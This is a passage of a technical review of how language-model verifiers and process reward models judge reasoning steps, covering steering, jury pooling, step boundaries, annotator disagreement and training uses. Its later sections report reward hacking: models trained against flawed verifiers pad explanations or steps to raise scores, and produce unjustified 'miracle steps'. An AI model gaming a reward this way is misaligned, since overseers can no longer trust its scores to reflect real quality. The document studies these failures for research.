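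They also found a way to adjust strictness inside the model. Its critiques usually discuss one step per paragraph. The researchers suspected that the model's internal state at the paragraph break already reflects whether it will accept the next step. They tested this as follows:

1. The verifier writes 16 critiques for each of 500 faulty solutions. The researchers keep the solutions that at least one critique passed and for which at least one other critique named the right step.
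2. They record the internal state, a long list of numbers, at the break before each critique discusses the faulty step.
3. They subtract the average state before false acceptances from the average state before correct rejections. The difference is a "strictness" direction.
4. When the verifier checks a new solution, they add a multiple of this direction to its state at each paragraph break.

On MATH problems, the best setting reduced false acceptances by 33.3%. A similar direction for leniency reduced false rejections by 56.5%. The critiques changed as well as the verdicts. One solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unmodified verifier accepted this, but the stricter version recalculated it and got the correct result, x + 59.

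Applying the same direction to every solution reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The full method, VerifySteer, adds a small classifier that predicts whether a solution is sound, then makes the verifier stricter on solutions that look faulty and more lenient on those that look sound. On Hard2Verify, this raised the first-error score of FARE-20B, a specially trained verifier, from 41.5 to 51.1. The share of errors it located rose from 28.5% to 37.3%, and the share of sound solutions it passed rose from 76.2% to 81.0%.

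The gains depend on the classifier. If it responds mainly to signs that the final answer is right, the method could make a verifier more likely to accept solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, which are the solutions where step-level checking is most useful.

### Pooling several judges

Running several verifiers on the same solution can help, but a majority vote is often a poor way to combine them. If three independent verifiers each catch 40% of faulty steps and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, each has a balanced F1 of 56. A majority vote catches only 35% of faulty steps, because at least two verifiers must flag the same step, and its balanced F1 is 52. Flagging every step that any verifier flags catches 78% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 14% of sound ones, for a balanced F1 of 82. Real verifiers tend to miss some of the same errors, so the gain should be smaller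 in practice.

The experiments mostly fit this pattern. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes of up to 16 quick judgements from gpt-oss-20b and found no meaningful improvement. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. With eight votes on Hard2Verify, Qwen3-8B accepted many more sound solutions but located hardly any more errors.

In Reasoning Jury, each judge first lists the defects it finds, giving the step, an explanation, the severity and a supporting quotation for each. The system then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, another model call takes the original solution and all the lists and produces a single verdict. In deliberation, the judges debate the defects, moderated by a model that receives their arguments but not the problem or the solution.

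With deliberation, a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b reached a balanced F1 of 82.3 on Hard2Verify, 13 points above its best single member and close to GPT-5.4's 83.9. The gain therefore did not require different models, and it came mostly from catching more faulty steps. Accepting every defect that any judge listed achieved most of the improvement, and did better than deliberation for two of the six juries that Wang and colleagues tested. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation.

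Pooling models adds little when one is much better than the rest. A jury that included GPT-5.4 scored 84.4, only half a point more than GPT-5.4 alone. The other four models together scored 81.7, eight points more than the best of them alone.

Juries of cheap models can also cost less than one expensive judge. Checking a solution cost about 40 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, 6 cents with the gpt-oss jury using deliberation and 3 cents using consolidation. On DeltaBench, the jury scored 61.5 with deliberation, three points higher than Opus.

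Kong and colleagues used a stricter form of pooling to grade proofs. Their trained verifier checks each proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if it passes every check. This rule catches more errors but also rejects more valid proofs. To keep the verifier from rejecting too much on each check, they added about 1,200 repaired proofs to its training data as examples of valid work.

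The benchmark scores for Reasoning Jury depend only on which steps it flags, so they don't measure whether its explanations are right. Wang and colleagues tested the explanations indirectly on 877 solutions to competition problems in which a jury had found defects. The model that wrote the solutions retried each problem and got 71.2% right when given only the locations of the defects, and 76.2% when also given the explanations and severity ratings.

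## Why verdicts on single steps are unreliable

Stronger models should make better verifiers, but some of the difficulty comes from the task itself. Anyone judging a step must first decide where it begins and ends, which assumptions it may rely on, and whether an idea the model later drops counts as a mistake, and careful people disagree on these questions.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

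Most systems start a new step at every blank line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends this rule by arguing that the line breaks in PRM800K often matched natural moves from one subgoal to the next, but concedes that researchers have done little to test it directly.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, print a derivation that the rule divides badly. A small Qwen model is working out the magnitude of a fraction, with z² + 4i − 3 on top and z − i + 2 below, where z = x + yi. The blank lines produce these five steps:

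1. "Similarly, for the second term, we have:"
2. The same fraction, with x + yi in place of z.
3. A correct expansion of the top.
4. An expansion of the bottom to (x + 2) + yi.
5. "Using the same logic as above, the magnitude is:"

Steps 1 and 5 only introduce formulas, so there is almost nothing in them to judge. Step 4 is wrong because the denominator should be (x + 2) + (y − 1)i. Suppose a verifier gives step 4 a score of 0.20 and the others 0.95. The average is 0.80, and four of the five steps pass. Xiong and colleagues' own method puts all these lines, and the formula after them, into one step. That step contains the error, so it might score 0.20, and then none of the derivation would pass, even though the wording is the same. The minimum step score would be 0.20 either way, so some scoring rules are less sensitive to line breaks than others.

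Zheng and colleagues describe a related problem in their survey of PRMs. A PRM can penalise a valid but incomplete step because the reasoning was split at an awkward point. They conclude that the field has no principled way to determine where a thought begins and ends.

Xiong and colleagues instead train the model to divide its own solutions into steps. A larger model first divides sample solutions so that each step has a single purpose and an unbroken line of logic, and the smaller model learns from these. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0, while accuracy on MATH problems barely changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after). The method could matter more for models that reason at length, because blank lines divide the output of most open reasoning models into over 150 steps of only about 30 tokens each. Xiong and colleagues lacked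 the computing resources to test it on such models. But when steps are longer, a verdict of "wrong" leaves more text to search for the mistake.

In their work on Reasoning Jury, Wang and colleagues note that when a language model divides a finished solution into steps, the boundaries change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text. They chose a simpler rule, which starts a new step at a blank line only if the line follows the end of a sentence. This would keep "we have:" together with its formula.

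### Experts disagree about which step is wrong

Annotators in the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* agreed far more often on whether a physics solution contained an error than on which step contained it. Agreement on the step was still only 64% when choosing neighbouring steps counted as agreeing.

Some of this gap is unavoidable, since asking whether there is an error allows two answers, while asking where it is may allow a dozen. Agreement also depends on the material and the instructions. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, three people labelled errors in models' reasoning steps, and each pair agreed between 89% and 93% of the time. Their guidelines told them to mark an error when in doubt, which probably helped. They also had a separate label, "cascading error", for a step whose premise comes directly from an earlier faulty conclusion, so they didn't have to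 record it as a new mistake.

Chance can inflate raw agreement percentages like these. If 90% of steps are sound, two people who each flag a random tenth of them will agree 82% of the time. Pham and colleagues' annotators still agreed well after a correction for chance, but their task was narrower.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) had five people label each step and examined the steps on which no more than two of them chose the same label. Among 52 disputed judgements about logic, 42% involved a calculation or a unit of measurement, and 29% involved an invalid inference in a previous step, though a single dispute could have several causes. The researchers put questions with disputed steps into a separate collection instead of choosing a label for those steps.

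Disagreement between annotators makes a verifier's score hard to interpret. If two experts choose the same step only half the time, a verifier that matches one of them perfectly will still get a mediocre score when graded against the other's labels. Benchmark builders often discard disputed solutions, as ProcessBench did. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the solutions that remain are probably easier to judge than those the verifier will be used on.

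### The first visible error may not be the original one

A common way to find the first error is to read from the beginning and stop at the first step that does not follow. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that this step can be a symptom instead of the cause.

Suppose a chain of thought about a patient rules out infection at step 2 because there is no fever. Steps 3 to 5 are sensible reasoning towards an autoimmune disease, and step 6 has to explain away a blood test that suggests a bacterial infection. A reader working forwards might well accept step 2 and flag step 6, but rewriting step 6 would not repair the diagnosis, because it rests on step 2.

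Their method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), prompts an existing language model and needs no training:

1. **Check each step in two directions.** The incoming check asks whether the problem and the earlier steps support the step. The outgoing check asks whether the step is a sound basis for the next one.
2. **Look more closely where the checks disagree.** If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the model breaks it and the next step into smaller parts and checks again.
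3. **List the suspects.** The model reads the whole solution and proposes up to five steps where the error may have begun. The list also keeps the step where the fault became visible.
4. **Try a repair.** The model rewrites each suspect and repeats the two checks. A rewrite that removes the conflict is evidence that the error began there.
5. **Choose.** The model weighs this evidence and names one step.

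The outgoing check covers only the next step, so it could not connect step 2 of the medical example with step 6. PRO would have to find that link when it reads the whole solution to list suspect steps.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with Graph of Verification (GoV), a method that checks blocks of reasoning in forward order. The table gives averages over four language models, in percent. The mathematics solutions come from the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, and the researchers planted the errors in the medical solutions.

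| Test | Errors located, GoV | Errors located, PRO | Sound solutions passed, GoV | Sound solutions passed, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (400 solutions) | 71.9 | 74.0 | 95.2 | 93.3 |
| Medicine (450 solutions) | 25.7 | 36.9 | 77.4 | 69.8 |

In mathematics, the two methods performed similarly, though PRO found slightly more errors and wrongly rejected slightly more sound solutions. In medicine, PRO correctly located 11 percentage points more of the errors, but it also wrongly rejected nearly 8 points more of the sound solutions. It still missed almost two thirds of the errors or placed them at the wrong step.

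A third test better supports the idea that errors become harder to trace as they spread. It uses sums over triangles of numbers of adjustable depth. GoV's score fell from 99.4% at depth 2 to 46.6% at depth 8, and PRO's fell from 98.4% to 56.5%.

The extra evidence can also mislead. With one of the four models, the full method located 68.1% of errors in the mathematics solutions. Without the outgoing check, the closer look and the final choice among suspects, it located 56.3%. Removing only the final choice reduced the figure to 44.9%, so the outgoing check and the closer look made results worse unless the model had a good way to weigh the evidence they produced.

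Knowing the right answer may lead a checker to flag a later consequence of an error instead of the error itself. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checkers flagged a step after the true first error in 21% of faulty solutions without the certified answer and in 35% with it.

### Ideas that a model tries and drops

Reasoning models often try an idea, notice a problem and change course. In one chain of thought, a model put the mass of an ethoxy group (a small part of a molecule) at 31, wrote "Wait", and correctly recalculated it as 45. The 31 is an error, but the final answer doesn't depend on it.

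*ReasoningFlow* measures how common this is. The researchers divided each chain into short steps and linked each step to the earlier ones it uses, answers, checks or contradicts. Human annotators first labelled 31 chains and agreed closely on the steps' roles and the links between them. Gemini models then annotated another 1,260 chains, with almost 248,000 steps, on competition mathematics, science questions and debating topics. Another Gemini model judged whether the steps in the mathematics and science chains were valid.

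In the three reasoning models, the errors divided as follows:

- 79.6% had no connection to the final answer.
- 14.4% fed into a wrong answer.
- 6.0% fed into an answer that was nevertheless right.

The first figure may be too high. The automatic links had an F1 score of only 0.65 against the hand-labelled chains (1 would be perfect), although this rose to 0.87 on 30 chains where people corrected the model's own annotations. A missing link can make an error look unused when the answer depends on it. It could also make a sound step look invalid, because the judge of validity was given only the linked earlier steps.

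Models' assessments of their own steps are an imperfect guide to which ones are wrong. On average, a model checked a recent step about 19 times per chain and a finished answer six times. When it explicitly contradicted or corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were valid, so many corrections changed a step that was already right. In mathematics and science, 78% of the steps that reasoning models commented on positively were correct, as were 46% of those they commented on negatively.

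Correct reasoning may also include a false assumption made on purpose. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes the opposite of the statement to be proved and derives a contradiction. *ReasoningFlow* contains 161 such patterns, and 2,514 in which the model works through alternative assumptions one at a time. A verifier that checks only whether each statement is true would wrongly flag the false assumption.

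Existing PRMs are more likely to reject a solution with a right answer if the model made a mistake and then corrected it. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of solutions with right answers, one without errors and one with corrected mistakes. The Math-Shepherd PRM accepted 79% of the first set and 27% of the second. A PRM from Skywork accepted 93% and 59%, and one from Qwen accepted 98% and 88%. Yang and colleagues count rejections of the second set as mistakes because the solutions end correctly, but they would be right under a rule that fails a solution for any false claim.

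They propose two labelling rules. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on a mistake is also wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is right. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failures of AI coding agents, uses a more lenient rule. Its annotators mark an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so a wrong hypothesis does not count while the agent is still exploring. Suppose that, before correcting the mass of the ethoxy group, the model had also used the 31 to reject a possible molecule. The rules would label the three steps differently:

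| Rule | Calculates 31 | Rejects a molecule because of it | Recalculates 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after an error is wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Labelling stops at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Error propagation and cessation | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Only settled directions count | No error | No error | No error |

Yang and colleagues trained a PRM with 7 billion parameters on steps that an o1-type reasoning model had labelled using their two rules. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 at judging steps in long chains, compared with 0.77 for the best existing PRM. The test labels came from o1 and human annotators. If those labels followed the same two rules, the new PRM had an advantage.

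As with the physics solutions, the right rule depends on the purpose. A verifier could serve several purposes by marking each faulty step as wrong and reporting whether the final argument uses it. Judging whether the argument uses a step is harder, because it requires knowing how the steps in the whole chain depend on each other.

Keeping track of assumptions matters for the same reason. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) follows a model through a logic-grid puzzle. At step 66, the model splits the problem into two cases. Step 90 contradicts the assumption of the current case, and at step 112 the model correctly abandons that case. A Qwen PRM missed the contradiction and flagged the correct retraction as an error.

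ARBOR avoids this by separating reading from checking. A language model translates each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or closing a case. An ordinary program then maintains a tree of everything established so far and tests each new step against the relevant branch.

On puzzles, arithmetic games and planning problems, four annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged, compared with 9% of those that the PRM flagged. Of all the confirmed cases that any method found, ARBOR caught 80% and the PRM 9%. The comparison put the PRM at a disadvantage because it was trained on mathematics and because Li and colleagues made it flag its lowest-scoring steps until they covered as much text as ARBOR's, whether or not their scores indicated errors. ARBOR also needs a formal description of each task and a program that can work out which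 positions still lead to a solution, so it would not transfer easily to a legal or medical argument.

### Missing steps and unstated premises

Written arguments leave out some of their reasoning, so a verifier has to decide how much to fill in. A solution about whole numbers might say "n² is even, so n is even". This is correct, and a mathematician would supply the missing reason without comment. "n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4" looks just as natural, but it is false for n = 2. A verifier that accepts only stated premises would reject both lines, while one that fills in missing reasons might accept both.

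Annotation rules also differ on whether a poorly justified step is an error. The annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* leaned towards marking an error when a step had insufficient justification, while the Durham rules did not count a plausible but unsupported claim as an error. A verifier trained on one set of labels would therefore seem too strict or too lenient when tested on the other.

In problems with images, the unstated premise is often what the picture shows. *Grounding the Score* gives an example of a PRM rewarding a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that was not in the picture. The calculation may be correct for a shape with a hole, so a verifier that checks only the inference can miss the error. Misreading the image is the most common kind of step error in VisualProcessBench, a set of human-labelled solutions to problems with images.

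The remedy in *Grounding the Score* is explicit visual premise verification. The model that solves the problem must state what each step assumes about the image, such as "the radius is 2". Separately, another model extracts a list of facts from the image. A matching procedure gives each of the M claims a support score p between 0 and 1, and the reliability of the solution's visual claims is approximately their geometric mean:

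r = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M).

Step scores range from −1 (wrong) to +1 (right). The system multiplies the score of each step that relies on the image by a factor near 1 when r is high and near 0 when r is low, so a low r moves the score towards neutral.

For example, if two claims have support of 0.9 and a third, about the hole, has 0.01, then r is about 0.20. If the factor at that r is 0.05, a confident score of +0.8 for the step about the hole would shrink to +0.04. But r applies to the whole solution, so the factor also weakens the scores of steps that read the image correctly. A step that the verifier had rightly scored −0.8 would rise to −0.04.

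Adding this check to existing judges improved their overall scores on VisualProcessBench. The gain was largest for Qwen3-VL-235B, from 58.5 to 65.5, and small for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 67.1 to 68.6. Some judges got worse on parts of the benchmark, by up to 2.3 points. The method depends on the solving model declaring its assumptions and the other model reading the image correctly. Performance fell steadily when the researchers corrupted the extracted facts.

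### Small error rates add up over long chains

Even a very accurate judge of single steps can be a poor judge of whole solutions. If a judge is right about each step with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it is right about all T steps is

P = a^T.

If errors are independent, a judge that is 98% accurate per step has an 82% chance of judging every step correctly in a 10-step chain and a 36% chance in a 50-step chain. Splitting a long chain of thought at blank lines produces about 150 steps, which lowers the chance to about 5%. To judge 90% of 50-step chains without a mistake, the judge would need about 99.8% accuracy per step.

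The effect is worst for sound solutions, because one false alarm is enough to reject a solution. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, it will reject 64% of sound 50-step solutions. Finding the first error in a faulty solution can be easier. If the error is at step 4, the judge needs only four correct verdicts, which has a probability of 92%.

A judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge that misunderstands a problem will tend to misjudge several steps of the same solution, and one that accepts a false result will probably accept the steps that use it. This clustering makes whole-solution accuracy higher than the formula predicts. For example, if a judge gets a fifth of the steps wrong in one tenth of the solutions and makes no mistakes in the rest, it is 98% accurate per step and judges 90% of solutions perfectly, whatever their length. However, per-step accuracy measured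 on short solutions may not hold for long ones, where a step can depend on something hundreds of lines earlier.

A checker that reads the whole solution at once does not make a separate decision about each step, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checkers located the error in 26% of faulty solutions when they read the whole text and in 20% when they judged one step at a time. But the step-by-step checkers also could not see later steps, so accumulated mistakes may not explain all of the difference.

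Researchers who favour step-level checking can argue that even a rough error location is useful. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reports that models can correct their reasoning errors if they are told where the errors are. In the Reasoning Jury retry experiment, Wang and colleagues raised accuracy from 57.6% to 71.2% using step locations alone. Some of that gain may come just from the second attempt, since the main comparison did not include a retry without feedback.

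## What happens when step scores are used to select or train models

Benchmarks such as ProcessBench test a verifier on solutions that researchers collected beforehand. In use, the verifier's scores influence which solutions best-of-N selection chooses and which become more common through reinforcement learning. Both processes favour good solutions, but also bad ones that the verifier overrates.

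Suppose that a share p of a generator's solutions are sound, and that the verifier accepts a share c of the sound solutions and a share a of the faulty ones. Then

share of accepted solutions that are sound = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × a).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of sound solutions and 2% of faulty ones. If half of the generator's solutions are sound, 98% of the accepted solutions will be sound. On hard problems where only 1% of the generator's solutions are sound, that figure drops to 31%, even though the verifier's acceptance rates are the same.

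In theoretical work, a verifier is complete if it accepts every sound solution (c = 1) and sound if it accepts no faulty one (a = 0). Selection can work without completeness. A verifier that accepts only 30% of sound solutions but no faulty ones will still find a sound solution if the generator produces enough of them. But if the verifier accepts some faulty solutions, extra samples also give it more chances to accept one. If one solution in 1,000 is faulty but scores above every sound one, the chance that best-of-N selection picks such a solution is 1% with 10 samples and 84% with 1,860. Lightman and colleagues' PRM kept its lead with 1,860 samples, so their generator must rarely have produced such solutions.

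Training also changes the generator, so a kind of argument that once appeared in one solution in 1,000 can become the model's usual one if it earns a high reward. This is called reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

### An exact measurement of reward hacking

Researchers can rarely observe reward hacking directly because they have no perfect measure of quality to compare with the reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a narrow task that has such a measure.

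The task concerns policy gates, which are programs that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a request. Each gate takes ten features as input, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, and outputs "allow" or "block". The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so software can work out exactly which features settled each decision. A language model explains a decision in words, and a program extracts the features the explanation cites.

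True quality measures how well an explanation matches the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision. Each reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer settle it if any feature were removed. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching reason that the explanation covers. True quality is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or naming the wrong decision. It grades the reasons given for a decision rather than a sequence of steps.

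The researchers then made seven worse verifiers, each with one realistic defect. Before any training, they measured each verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher when their true quality differs. A tie counts as half. Perfect ranking gives 0 and random guessing gives 0.5.

They trained the same model for 150 steps against each verifier and used the exact measure to track its true quality, which started at 0.731. Two figures in the last column are from two training runs.

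| Training reward | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Answer only: is the stated decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors in 15% of extracted features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
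| Outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency reward led to the clearest case of reward hacking. In the first run, the verifier scored the trained model's explanations at 0.940 on held-out gates, while their true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features, and one late explanation cited eight when only three mattered. If those three form the only minimal reason, the explanation has a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.55. It is still perfectly sufficient, because adding features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient. The explanations didn't get longer, so a length check would have missed the padding.

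The answer-only reward failed differently. Like the method that trains TIPS, this training compares each explanation's reward with the average for its group. Almost every explanation stated the right decision from the start, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the rewards in a group were the same and the model had nothing to learn from. The model's true quality ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of where it began. Stating the decision is the easy part of this task, and an answer-only reward would remain informative for longer on problems that a model often gets wrong.

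Some inaccurate verifiers did no clear harm. One that used an outdated policy scored the model trained with it at only 0.619 when the true quality was 0.875, but it ranked explanations almost correctly, and training relies mostly on the ranking. The model trained with the language-model judge improved about as much as with the exact reward, although the researchers ran this test only once. The judge's selection error was low, even though it initially scored explanations too high and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit it.

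Selection error doesn't explain everything. With random errors in 30% of features, it was 0.308, higher than for the sufficiency reward, yet the final quality was similar (0.641). Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the errors. They call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. In their main experiments,

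damage ≈ β × s × u,

where damage is the true quality lost compared with training on the exact reward, s is the selection error on the training gates, and u is the share of training steps with any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier gives the model a bad habit to learn, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes some of the training. They therefore recommend erring on the side of strictness. They also cite an experiment on GSM8K in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances, so the advice may not apply to every kind of error.

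The size of the effect did not replicate. In ten further runs with different software and two base models, the sufficiency reward did damage every time, and in seven runs the damage was more than two standard errors from zero. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments, and the values of β fell to 0.565 and 0.175. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained parameters and numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. They trained no model larger than about 4 billion parameters, and all the evidence of damage comes from one family of artificial policies.

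In one test, where the models explained decisions made by real access policies, even the exact measure failed to detect the padding. The hacked model cited nearly every feature, and its precision tied for the lowest of any version. It still had the highest F1 score, 0.779, because citing everything lowers F1 only slightly when recall is nearly perfect and many of the features matter.

### Why DeepSeek did not train on a process reward model

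*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model of the same name, gives three reasons for not relying on PRMs. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up with the model takes more computation and complicates training.

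DeepSeek trained the model mainly on rewards that a program could calculate, such as whether a mathematical answer was right. It found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but concluded that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw the reward hacking that DeepSeek describes. They started from GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rewards correct answers and compares each solution with others to the same problem. In a version called Blend, they added a PRM's average step score to the reward. The model began to write long solutions with repetitive steps, which raised the average score, and its solutions became much less varied.

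When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was used as a reward in training, all three models tested had lower average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks than with answer-only training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.3% instead of 49.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 15.7% instead of 23.6%. The PRM was one of the better ones at finding errors on ProcessBench, but that did not make it a safe reward. The larger drop for Llama could be because the PRM had learned from the output of Qwen models.

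### Keeping the checked answer in charge

Ye and colleagues' alternative, PROF, uses the PRM to decide which solutions to train on but never adds its scores to the reward:

1. The model writes more solutions to a problem than the training step needs, and a program checks the answers.
2. The PRM scores every step, and the system averages the scores for each solution. It marks down solutions with only one step or with too many.
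3. Among right-answer solutions, it keeps those with the highest averages.
4. Among wrong-answer solutions, it either keeps a random selection or keeps those with the lowest averages.
5. GRPO trains on the remaining solutions, with rewards that depend only on the answer.

A model can't earn a reward for a wrong answer through a high PRM score, because the answer check still determines whether training encourages or discourages a solution. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

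| Model | Answer only (GRPO) | Blend | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

The better version of PROF scores about two to three points higher than answer-only training, but which version is better depends on the model. PROF also uses extra computation to generate and score solutions that it then discards. Ye and colleagues report that PROF still outperformed GRPO when both had the same budget.

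PROF improves reasoning less than the idea behind it suggests. Before training, the language model Claude flagged flawed reasoning in 26% of the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions with correct answers. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of these flawed solutions, compared with about 50% expected from discarding half at random. About 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed. After training, Claude flagged 6% of correct-answer solutions with PROF and 8% with answer-only training. Answer-only training therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, although the audits before and after training may have covered different problems. This fits the earlier finding that answer-only rewards can produce mostly valid chains.

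*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only when the answer check provides no information. If a model solves a problem with probability p and writes G solutions, all G rewards are the same with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With a 5% success rate and eight solutions, all eight fail 66% of the time, and their rewards give GRPO no training signal. A 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 41.7% of problems from MATH and 79.2% from a harder set, and one round of GRPO training barely changed these figures.

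When at least one solution is right and one is wrong, VeriGate is identical to GRPO. When all are wrong, it credits each step with its own PRM score plus the scores of all later steps. Three steps scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would get credits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. VeriGate then subtracts the average credit across all solutions to that problem and divides by the standard deviation, so training encourages steps with above-average credit and discourages the rest.

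Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved average accuracy on six benchmarks by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are probably relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise accuracy from 30% to 36%, for example.

They also prove that a model can't gain from a trick that raises every credit for a problem by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor, because the averaging cancels it out. This covers only some forms of hacking. If the PRM overrated each of three steps by 0.1, their credits would rise by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, not uniformly. Adding unnecessary steps with good scores would raise the credit of every earlier step, and Blend's failure involved this kind of padding. VeriGate gives the model fewer opportunities to benefit from such hacking because the PRM has no influence once any solution is right.

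However, the PRM takes over only on the hardest problems, where it is least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but it gave low scores to many correct solutions to problems in the harder set.

Both methods respond to DeepSeek's third objection, that models exploit a PRM. They still rely on an existing PRM and its division into steps, so the first two objections remain.

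### Rubrics against miracle steps

Another approach is to score the whole solution against criteria written for each problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses this approach to address what it calls miracle steps, where a solution jumps to the right result without deriving it. In one example, a model had to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. After two failed guesses, it suddenly tried f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is the correct pair, tested it only for n = 1, and declared it the only solution.

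The model may sometimes remember the answer. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers, the right one was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other faulty reasoning. They think memorisation probably contributes to miracle steps but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce a remembered answer as much as a derived one.

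The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a rubric for each training problem. A rubric might require a solution to rule out division by zero, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases, but it should accept any valid method. They trained a small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric, then used its scores as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained another copy of the Qwen model on final answers alone.

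On the 2024 AIME, the model trained with rubric rewards produced at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6% of problems, compared with 26.7% for answer-only rewards. A verified solution has the right answer and reasoning that passes a check by Gemini. When only the answer had to be right, the figures were about 84% and 58%, so the rubrics also helped the model find more right answers. In a sample of faulty solutions with right answers, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while harmless errors rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to the model writing out more of its working.

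Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples used to train the reward model, and judged the results. The researchers checked its judgements against experts' (F1 score 0.90) and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but a judge from another developer would have provided stronger evidence. The metric is also sensitive to judging errors, because one false acceptance in 1,024 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved. If Gemini wrongly accepted 1% of solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, a problem with 70 such solutions would have about an even chance of being counted as solved. These errors affect both models, so the absolute figures are less trustworthy than the difference between the models.

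The rubric scorer makes mistakes too. About 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks had faulty reasoning. It also stays fixed during training, and the researchers warn that it could undervalue valid new methods as the model improves.

### Whether step labels contain more information

All these experiments depend on particular algorithms. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether learning from outcomes inevitably requires much more data. In their mathematical model, a solution has H steps, each with its own reward. The learner sees every reward under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision.

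Their main assumption, called coverage, is that the training data includes the situations a good policy would encounter, and that none of these is too much rarer in the data than under that policy. Covering whole solutions looks far more demanding than covering individual situations. If each of 20 steps is twice as likely under a good policy as in the data, the whole solution is about a million times as likely.

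Jia and colleagues prove that if the data cover the individual situations, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially, rather than exponentially, more data than process supervision as H grows. They conclude that any large gap between the two in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a lack of information in outcome labels. A polynomial factor can still be large; a factor of H cubed, for example, would be 8,000 for 20 steps.

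The theorem is less helpful for a language model if a "situation" means all the text so far, because the last situation then includes nearly the whole solution and is about as hard to cover as whole solutions are. The coverage assumption is most plausible when the original model already writes good solutions fairly often.

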